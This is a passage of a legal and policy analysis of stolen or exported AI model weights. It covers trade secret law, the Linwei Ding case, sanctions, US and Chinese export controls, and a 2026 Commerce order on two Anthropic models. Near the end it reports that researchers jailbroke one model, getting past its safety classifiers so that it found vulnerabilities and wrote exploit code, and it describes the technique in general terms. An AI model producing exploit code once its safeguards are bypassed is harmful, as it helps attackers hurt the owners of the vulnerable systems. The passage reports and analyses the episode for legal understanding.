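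Tishler also imagines a startup that innocently builds a product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it from a closed one. The startup is liable only if it had reason to know that the model contained someone else's secret. An accusation from the White House would put the startup on notice of a dispute, but the startup still would not know whether there was a secret or whether anyone had taken it.

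### What a civil court can order

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a court order a defendant to stop using the secret and to take steps to protect it, such as deleting copies and reporting who else has them. A court may not bar someone from taking a new job merely because of what they know. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

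The owner can also recover its actual loss, plus whatever the defendant gained beyond that loss. Alternatively, the court can award a reasonable royalty, which is an estimate of what the defendant would have paid for permission. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may increase the damages to as much as three times the original sum and make the defendant pay the owner's legal fees.

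These measures could produce very different sums for stolen weights. The lab may find it hard to prove that it lost many customers, while the thief has avoided the whole cost of training. Appeals courts disagree about when an owner can recover that saving. In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, upheld an award of $140 million based on research and development costs that the defendant had avoided. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit, in New York, threw out an award of about $285 million for avoided costs. It reasoned that the software company TriZetto still had valuable secrets, that an injunction had stopped the defendant from using them, and that lost profits covered the harm. A lab that caught a thief early and got an injunction would be in much the same position as TriZetto, so it might recover very little in the Second Circuit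 for a theft that would bring a large award in the Seventh.

In extraordinary cases a court can order officers to seize property without warning the defendant. The owner must show, among other things, that the defendant has the secret, that the owner is likely to win, and that the defendant would hide or destroy the material if notified of an ordinary order. The owner must also describe what the officers should take and, as far as reasonably possible, where they will find it. Seizure could work well against an engineer who has the weights on a drive at home and a flight booked for the next morning. It helps much less if he has already uploaded the weights to a server abroad, or if the lab knows only that someone copied them.

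### The two crimes, and the Google engineer

Section 1832 of the federal criminal code punishes theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. An individual faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 on each count. Section 1831, which covers economic espionage, applies when the defendant intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, its agent or a foreign instrumentality. OpenJurist's *18 USC 1839* defines a foreign instrumentality to include companies that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. The maximum penalty for an individual under Section 1831 is fifteen years in prison and a $5 million fine.

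A convicted company can be fined much more. The maximum is $5 million for theft and $10 million for espionage, or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided, so the maximum for a frontier model's weights could be several billion dollars.

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, tested both provisions and is the closest criminal case so far to a theft of weights. Ding joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. During this period,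 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another, Zhisuan. He told Zhisuan's investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The secrets concerned the hardware and software for training and running models. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* lists the design of Google's custom AI chips and its systems of graphics processors, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. It does not mention weights. Ding's method of pasting material into a notes application would not have worked for terabytes of weights.

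In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for each of seven categories of secret. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. In August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

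The espionage counts failed because of timing. Prosecutors had to show that when Ding stole the secrets, he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. They did not have to show that a foreign government had sponsored the theft, as Chhabria had ruled earlier in the case, according to Courthouse News. The uploads ended in April 2023, but the evidence about working with Chinese state bodies came mostly from September 2023 onwards. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer that December, but prosecutors had not presented this to the jury as a separate theft. Even the later evidence showed only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

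On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

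One case is weak evidence of the sentence a weights thief would get. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the acquittal ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and a judge might treat the theft of a complete, working model far more severely. The espionage ruling is a better guide to future cases. Under it, an engineer who steals weights to start a company and only later looks for state money may be guilty of theft but not espionage, however useful the model is to the foreign government.

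Neither Ding's case nor xAI's suits involved a stolen weights file, and no decided trade secret case appears to have involved one. The law on stolen weights therefore comes from cases about other kinds of information.

### Reaching a taker abroad

Section 1837 extends these laws to conduct outside the United States if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States.

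*Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* shows how much that second condition can cover. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired three engineers from Motorola in Malaysia, who downloaded thousands of confidential files before leaving Motorola. Hytera used the material, including source code, to build competing radios, which it sold worldwide. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit held that Section 1837 applies to civil claims as well as crimes. Misappropriation includes using a secret, so Hytera's promotion of the radios at American trade shows was an act in furtherance in the United States. Motorola could therefore recover Hytera's profits from sales worldwide. The court upheld $135.8 million in compensation under the federal statute and another $271.6 million, twice that amount, as punishment.

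A theft of weights from an American data centre should meet the condition more easily, because the copying would take place in the United States. If someone stole the weights from a server in another country, the lab would have to show another act in the United States, such as selling access to the stolen model to customers there. Section 1837 does not give a court power over every foreign defendant or help the lab collect an award. Hytera had an American business to protect, but a company with no American customers, staff or bank accounts could ignore the judgment. The lab would then have to ask a foreign court to enforce it or bring a new case under that country's law.

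The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, lets the government act without going to court. It requires sanctions on foreign people and organisations that knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens US national security, foreign policy or the economy. The State Department first used it in February 2026, against the Russian broker Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports. The secrets were hacking tools from an American company.

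In October 2026 the department sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan, along with the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus and three entities connected to it. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the move "egregious" and promised "necessary measures".

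The sanctions came two months after Chhabria had found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. The two decisions are consistent because sanctions under the Act depend on whether the target took part in or benefited from the theft, which a private investor can do. Sanctions can also reach a backer that a lab would struggle to sue, but they don't compensate the lab or remove the secret from anyone's computer. They may have little effect on an investor that raises its money in China.

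Sanctions under the Act could also lead to the first official decision on whether distillation can be trade secret theft. The Act covers theft of trade secrets, so the State Department would have to conclude that a distiller had taken one. It could do so without a trial, where a lab would have to identify the secret and prove how the defendant got it. A sanctioned company could challenge the decision, but American judges usually defer to the government on sanctions.

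### When there is nobody to sue

Foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act makes an exception for commercial activity, but state hacking may not qualify. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), an American political fundraiser accused Qatar of hacking his computers. The Ninth Circuit dismissed his suit, holding that covert surveillance was not something private businesses do in a market. A lab might have a better argument against a government that sold access to a stolen model than against an intelligence service that kept the model for its own use.

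State-owned companies have less protection, but prosecuting them can take years and achieve nothing. The United States charged companies in China's state-owned Pangang Group over the theft of DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Walter Liew, a California businessman who sold the process, was sentenced to fifteen years in prison in 2014. The Justice Department dropped the Pangang case for good in July 2026, fifteen years after it began. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* concludes that a criminal court is often the "hardest and most resource intensive place to obtain a result" against a foreign competitor.

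A lab may also not know who took its weights. It can sue an unnamed defendant and use the court's power to demand records from internet and cloud companies, which would identify a thief who rented a server under a real name. But a competent state intelligence service would route the transfer through hacked machines in several countries. If the lab does not learn of the theft for years, the internet and cloud companies may have deleted their logs. The three-year limit on suing is less of a problem because it starts only when the lab discovers the theft or reasonably should have.

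An injunction can do little once the weights are public. It binds only the defendant and people who help the defendant after learning of the order, so it doesn't stop a stranger in another country from downloading the weights from a file-sharing network. The lab could sue downloaders one at a time, but each could argue that the weights were already generally known at the time of the download.

The original taker remains liable for destroying the secret, and the damages could in principle equal the secret's full value. A large company with American assets might be able to pay that much, but an engineer who posted a billion-dollar model online could pay at most a tiny fraction of its value.

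## When moving weights is an export

Trade secret law lets a lab send its own weights abroad, but under export control the government can punish the lab for doing so without a required licence. If a foreign hacker steals the weights, whether the government can punish the lab depends on whether American rules count the theft as an export and, if so, whether that export needed a licence.

### Sending, taking and showing

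Two of the meanings that BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* gives to "export" matter for weights. The first is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. A lab exports its weights when it uploads them from Virginia to a data centre in Ireland, even if it owns the data centre and no outsider sees the file. An engineer who flies to Toronto with the weights on a drive also exports them, because the definition includes taking an item out of the country.

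The second meaning covers transfers that never cross a border. The rules treat releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. If weights count as technology, a lab in San Francisco makes a deemed export to Brazil when it lets a Brazilian engineer on a work visa copy them to her workstation there. The rule would not apply if she had a green card, because a permanent resident is not a foreign person for this purpose.

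BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as a foreign person's inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code, or an exchange of either in speech or writing. Permission to open a file is therefore not a release by itself, because nobody has seen the contents yet. The inspection test fits model weights poorly, since a person learns almost nothing by looking at billions of numbers. But a deemed export also includes "otherwise transferring" the technology, which should cover copying the file. An engineer who only runs the model through an internal interface sees its answers but not its weights, so the lab has probably not released the weights to her.

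The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine runs directly. Weights don't clearly belong to any of the three. If a court decided that they were more like object code, a lab could give them to a foreign employee in California without exporting anything, but sending them to her in Brazil would still be an export.

The rules also cover later movements. BIS defines a reexport as sending an item subject to the American rules from one foreign country to another. The lab in the earlier example would reexport its weights by copying them from Ireland to Singapore. Giving them to an Indian engineer in its Dublin office would be a deemed reexport to India, again assuming that weights are technology.

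All these events can be legal. They need a licence only if another part of the rules requires one for the item, destination, recipient or use involved.

### The entry for closed weights

The first place to look for such a requirement is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added ECCN 4E091 for the weights of certain closed models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so of the three categories, BIS had put these weights under technology.

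The entry covered a closed model if its developer trained it with 10^26 or more operations (individual additions and multiplications). Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) explains that the count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used about a fifth of the threshold, so BIS was mainly targeting future models.

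A lab needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world, including to close allies. The rule softened this with a licence exception, a standing permission that an exporter can use without applying. The text of the exception, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy kept by an archive of AI laws, set three conditions for weights:

- The recipient or its ultimate parent company had to have its headquarters in the United States or one of eighteen listed partners, such as Britain and Japan.
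- The recipient had to be located outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.
- The recipient had to store the weights in a facility that complied with three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centres.

BIS had written those guidelines for its "validated end-user" programme, under which it approves particular data centres to receive advanced chips. The storage condition applied whether or not BIS had approved the facility. An American lab could therefore copy its weights to its own data centre in Brazil without a licence if the data centre met the guidelines. If the data centre did not meet them, the lab would break the law by sending the weights there without a licence, even if nobody stole them.

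So for a time American export law contained a security standard for weights. But the exception's storage condition mattered only to a lab that wanted to send a copy abroad. A lab that kept every copy in the United States could store the weights insecurely without breaching the condition.

BIS also used a "foreign direct product" rule to claim authority over weights trained outside the United States. American officials had already used such rules to restrict chips made in foreign factories with American tools. If a company abroad trained a large enough closed model on advanced chips or computers that were subject to the American rules, the weights became subject to those rules too, wherever the company wanted to send them. A lab in Abu Dhabi that trained such a model on Nvidia's best chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Egypt. A controlled model remained controlled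 after further training or quantisation, which shrinks the file by storing each number less precisely.

BIS also added a warning sign for cloud companies to its guidance for exporters. A cloud company that helped train a covered model for a customer based outside the listed countries was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. BIS warned that if the customer exported them without a licence, the cloud company might have aided the violation.

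### Twenty-two months on the books

BIS never enforced the rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, now under the Trump administration, announced that it was rescinding the rule, would replace it later and had told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime.

An agency has to publish a new rule to repeal a regulation, not just a press release, and for a year and a half BIS did not. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule that the Commerce Department should have sent to Congress. The department replied that the press release was only a first step, and acknowledged that the Diffusion Rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished the repeal.

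In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on 12 May, GAO agreed that the planned repeal of the Diffusion Rule was not yet final. But it held that the department's blanket promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, because it set aside obligations for every company at once, and that the department had to submit it to Congress. The Diffusion Rule remained "legally in effect" until the department completed the repeal.

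GAO's decision made lawyers nervous, although it did not force BIS to enforce anything. Pillsbury, a law firm, advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because it was still in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. The firm also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally. On that reading, a company abroad could have violated the prohibition merely by storing weights it knew had been exported without a required license.

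BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly restricts chips for foreign data centres that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that ECCN 4E091 is among the provisions removed. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its direct-product rule for advanced chips, but the direct-product rule for weights depended on the deleted entry and now has nothing to apply to.

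Many descriptions of the entry are therefore out of date. Articles from 2025 often wrongly treat it as already repealed, while articles from the summer of 2026 describe it as still in effect, which was correct at the time but no longer is. A lab that exported covered weights without a licence between May 2025 and November 2026 may in theory still have committed a violation, but it would have a strong defence because the government had publicly said it would not enforce the rule.

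### What still applies

Weights can still fall under the export rules. BIS's *Part 734* applies the EAR to every item in the United States and every American-origin item anywhere, with exceptions such as published information. Covered items with no entry on the control list are classified as EAR99. Most ordinary consumer goods are EAR99, and exporters can send them to most of the world without a licence.

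That is probably the position of a closed frontier model today. It is somewhat uncertain because information outside the regulations' definition of "technology" is not subject to them, and BIS has deleted the only entry that expressly put weights in that category. A lab would be unwise to rely on this argument, because the definition includes information needed to use an item, and BIS would surely cite its 2025 decision. Weights built for a purpose already on the list, such as designing a controlled weapon, might also fall under a different entry.

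An EAR99 item still needs a licence in some cases, most of which depend on who will receive it and why:

- **Embargoed countries.** A lab cannot send its weights to North Korea or Cuba without permission.
- **Listed companies.** BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. For many of them, an exporter needs a licence to send anything subject to the EAR. BIS added Z.AI, one of the six companies in the distillation advisory, in January 2025, when it was called Zhipu.
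- **Weapons and military intelligence.** An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the recipient will use the item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles, or that the recipient is a military intelligence agency in one of several countries, including China.

BIS can also write to a single company to say that a specific transaction now needs a licence. Such an "is informed" letter lets the government restrict one model quickly without putting weights back on the list.

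The November 2026 rule adds little control over weights themselves. It requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides computing above a set threshold to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The rule covers the chips, the computers that contain them, and the software and technology associated with that hardware. A model that runs on the chips does not clearly fall into any of these categories. BIS is trying to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models on American hardware, and for now it has dropped the general control on finished models.

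An engineer who copies a closed model's weights in California and sends them to a company in China breaks export law if the company is on the Entity List. If the company is a small start-up that appears on no list and has no known connection with weapons or military intelligence, the engineer has stolen a trade secret but may have broken no export rule. In the autumn of 2025, the same transfer would have needed a licence whoever received it, provided the model was over the threshold.

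### China's draft restrictions

China proposed an export control entry for weights while the United States was preparing to drop its own. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one.

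*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the magazine *South Reviews*, summarises the draft's annex, which sets out the tests for models. The draft would restrict a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. It would also restrict models that provide services after training on China's "important data", and prohibit the export of models trained on its "core data", a more sensitive category in Chinese law.

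The first number is the same as in the American entry, but the alternatives make the Chinese test harder to avoid. An excellent model trained with much less computing would have fallen outside ECCN 4E091, but the Chinese draft could still restrict it for being in the top ten. Using a ranking also causes problems, because rankings differ and an unchanged model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones.

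Rong applies the draft to particular models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but it ranks in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0 is the most clearly affected because it is closed. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. That would exempt DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full weights DeepSeek has posted for anyone to download, and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

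Publishing a restricted model for the first time is slightly different. A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence, which the government would issue more or less on application. Xinhua's report, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), also gives the ministry's general test, which is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export, but a company could get an automatic licence to install it on its own foreign cloud, where the ministry sees less risk. Offering the model to foreign customers through an API, an app or a website would not count as an export, nor would putting a lightweight version on their devices.

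Both countries thus made an exception for a company sending weights to its own servers abroad. The American exception depended on how well the company guarded the building, while the Chinese one, at least as the spokesperson described it, depends more on who controls the cloud.

One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies, a requirement that lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. The company has to name the recipient, the country, the technology, its purpose and the expected price.

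The change-of-control trigger follows the attempted sale of Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. Rong credits the affair with pushing the government towards the new rules. A buyer who acquires a whole company gets its weights without anyone sending a file, so a rule that covered only transmissions would not cover the deal.

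### Has a robbed lab exported its weights?

Suppose a hacker abroad breaks into an American lab and copies its weights to a server in his own country. The weights have left the United States, so there has been an export. The hacker made that export, because the American definition includes "taking" an item out of the country.

The rule on releases supports this. It requires authorisation for any act that causes a release of technology or software "to yourself or another person", whether through "access information" or otherwise. Access information means passwords, decryption keys and similar means of opening protected data. Someone who uses a stolen password to obtain controlled technology causes a release to himself, so he needs the licence. A hacker is unlikely to apply for one, but prosecutors can use the rule to bring an extra charge.

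The same words could apply to a careless lab. If "any act" that causes a release to "another person" needs authorisation, an engineer who leaves a file on an open server may have committed such an act. Posting the weights at a public address by mistake looks much more like an export by the lab than failing to install a security update does. The posting is an act that leads directly to the download, whereas the missed update is an omission, and the theft happens only because someone else decides to break in.

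The lab could also be held responsible on the argument that it handed over the means of access. Many break-ins begin when an employee types a password into a fake login page. But under BIS's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information*, giving someone a password needs authorisation only if the person giving it knows that this will lead to an unauthorised release. An employee who sells the password to a foreign intelligence service knows this, but one who has been fooled by a hacker does not. The regulations count deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, so a manager who suspected the sale and chose not to look into it might also count as knowing.

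The knowledge test also helps a lab that gave nothing away, because it would be strange to hold a lab liable when someone stole its password but not when it was tricked into giving the password away.

The most serious argument against a lab that has been hacked relies on strict liability. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules, and a federal appeals court accepted this approach in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). A lab whose backup software automatically copied controlled weights to a country for which the export required a licence could owe a penalty even if nobody had noticed the setting. On this argument, a lab whose security software failed to stop a hacker would be in the same position.

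A lab is not liable for an export when a hacker steals its weights, because strict liability removes the need to prove a guilty mind but not the need to prove that the accused did something. The lab chose and ran the backup software that sent the file, but it did not send the file to the hacker. The regulations describe an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of an item abroad. A lab normally has that authority over its weights, so a government lawyer could argue that the lab is the exporter. But during a theft the lab doesn't control whether the file leaves or where it goes.

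The State Department's rules on military technology support the same reading, and BIS (2016) adopted its present definitions partly for consistency with them. The State Department explained that year that a release occurs when a foreign person actually gains access to technical data, and that the exporter is the person who *provided* the access. A company that gives a foreign contractor an account provides access, but one would not normally say that a burgled company provided access to the burglar.

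The government's best textual support is probably in the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, which forbids people to "cause" or "permit" a violation as well as to commit one. To permit something usually means to know about it and let it happen. On that reading, a lab might have permitted an export if it discovered a foreign intelligence service in its network and left the weights accessible while it decided what to do, or if it received a precise warning and ignored it. A lab that merely had mediocre security would not have permitted the export in the usual sense.

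BIS does not appear to have penalised a company simply because hackers stole its technology. This is only modest evidence, since agencies have good reasons not to punish victims whose cooperation they need, even when the law allows it. But together with the wording of the rules, it makes it fairly clear that a lab that loses its weights to a foreign hacker has not exported them, unless one of its own people sent the file, knowingly helped the thief, or knowingly let the theft go on.

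Much the same analysis applies when an insider sends the weights. If an engineer secretly sends them to a foreign company for his own benefit, he is the exporter, because he is not acting on his employer's behalf. If he sends them to a foreign contractor because his manager told him to, the lab is responsible, even if neither he nor the manager had heard of export controls.

Chinese law reaches the same result more directly. Its regulations on technology trade define an export as a transfer through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Theft is none of these, so it is not an export, and the new duty to register applies to companies that carry out an export.

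An American lab also has little to fear from these rules at present because even an act that causes a release needs authorisation only to the extent that an ordinary export would. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, sending closed weights to most countries needs no licence, so a theft by a hacker in one of those countries usually breaches no licence requirement. Whether the lab is responsible matters only when the thief is in an embargoed country, belongs to a listed organisation or falls under an end-use rule. It would matter far more if BIS restored a worldwide licence requirement.

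### Encrypted copies

A thief may also steal an encrypted file that he cannot read. Under section 734.18 of the regulations, sending or storing technology or software is not an export if the data is unclassified, encrypted end to end with sufficiently strong methods, and not intentionally stored in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. "End to end" means that the data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party, such as a cloud company, receives the means to decrypt it.

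A lab that keeps an encrypted backup in Ireland, with the keys in California, has therefore not exported its weights. If a foreign hacker copies the backup without the keys, no release has occurred, because under the regulations the ability to access properly encrypted data is not a release. If the hacker later steals the keys and decrypts the file, the release happens then, and the hacker is the one who causes it.

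The exclusion is less useful for weights than for most files. A design document can stay encrypted until an authorised engineer opens it, but a model has to be decrypted before it can answer questions. A lab that serves customers from a foreign data centre therefore needs decrypted weights there all day. It can rely on the exclusion when it transfers the weights and stores spare copies, but probably not for the copy it runs, which is also the one a thief would most want.

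### What a violation costs

A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The maximum prison term is twice that for trade secret theft, so export charges could add a good deal to an engineer's sentence if the transfer required a licence. Prosecutors would have to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, which is easier when he has disguised the transfer. Like trade secret charges, export charges have little effect on a hacker who never leaves his own country.

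The civil penalty is the one that a lab could incur by accident. For each violation, BIS can demand the greater of twice the transaction's value and a set sum, which was about $374,000 in 2025 and rises with inflation. The value of a chip shipment is usually the invoice price, but a lab that copies weights to its own data centre has no invoice. If BIS valued the transaction at nothing, the penalty would be the set sum, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. If BIS used the cost of training the model, the penalty could reach billions of dollars, and the lab would dispute it in court.

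BIS can also take away a company's right to export. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* says that BIS's 2025 guidance about Chinese chips warned of penalties including prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. A lab that runs its models in data centres around the world could find losing those privileges worse than a fine, because it might no longer be able to send new weights or equipment to its own sites.

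## How far export control reaches: hosted models and published weights

Users of a closed model never receive its weights, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated access to two of Anthropic's models as an export, and the company shut them off for every customer. Nobody had stolen any weights, but the case matters for theft because it tested how much of a model's use export law can control.

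### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and block the answers. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

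At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer against the government, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

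Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Its customers would have had trouble checking too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to look for internal software that automatically passed foreign employees' requests to the models.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter described the risk as use by military intelligence in China, Russia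 or other countries of concern.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Three days after the order, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein set out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Most of what the public knows about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing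 it down.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations without a licence, after assessing "diversion risks" (quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models. DW reports that in return Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

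Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Fable returned on 1 July.

### A tool for chip shipments

An "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The department had often followed them with public rules. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received letters about its exports to China as recently as 2025. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered foreign nationals of every country.

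Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but finds no precedent for using that risk to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

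The government's best answer is probably the risk of diversion. A customer in Canada could resell access to a Chinese intelligence agency, much as the "transfer stations" in the distillation advisory allegedly resold it to Chinese AI companies. That risk would justify strict checks on resellers, but it does not explain why the order covered a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office and not an American customer, who could resell access just as easily.

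The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits a worldwide order better because it is not limited to particular countries. Its examples of interim controls include informing a person that a licence is required. But it covers only technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which Congress required to include public notice and comment. It is unclear whether hosted models had been through that process.

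Both provisions also require something that export law can control. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, not their weights, which Mayer Brown believes had not been done before. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify any such item. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so the word could not have been meant to cover today's chatbots.

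Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, dangerous answers, and any access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, but a control on them would affect foreign employees who handle the file, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak, and not ordinary customers.

### Does an answer reveal the model?

To reach customers, the department had to treat access itself as an export. For a foreign national inside the United States, it had to show a release of technology or source code, which under the existing definition requires an inspection that reveals the technology or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that chatting with a model does not meet this test. When BIS revised the definition in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release and that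 potential access is not enough. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

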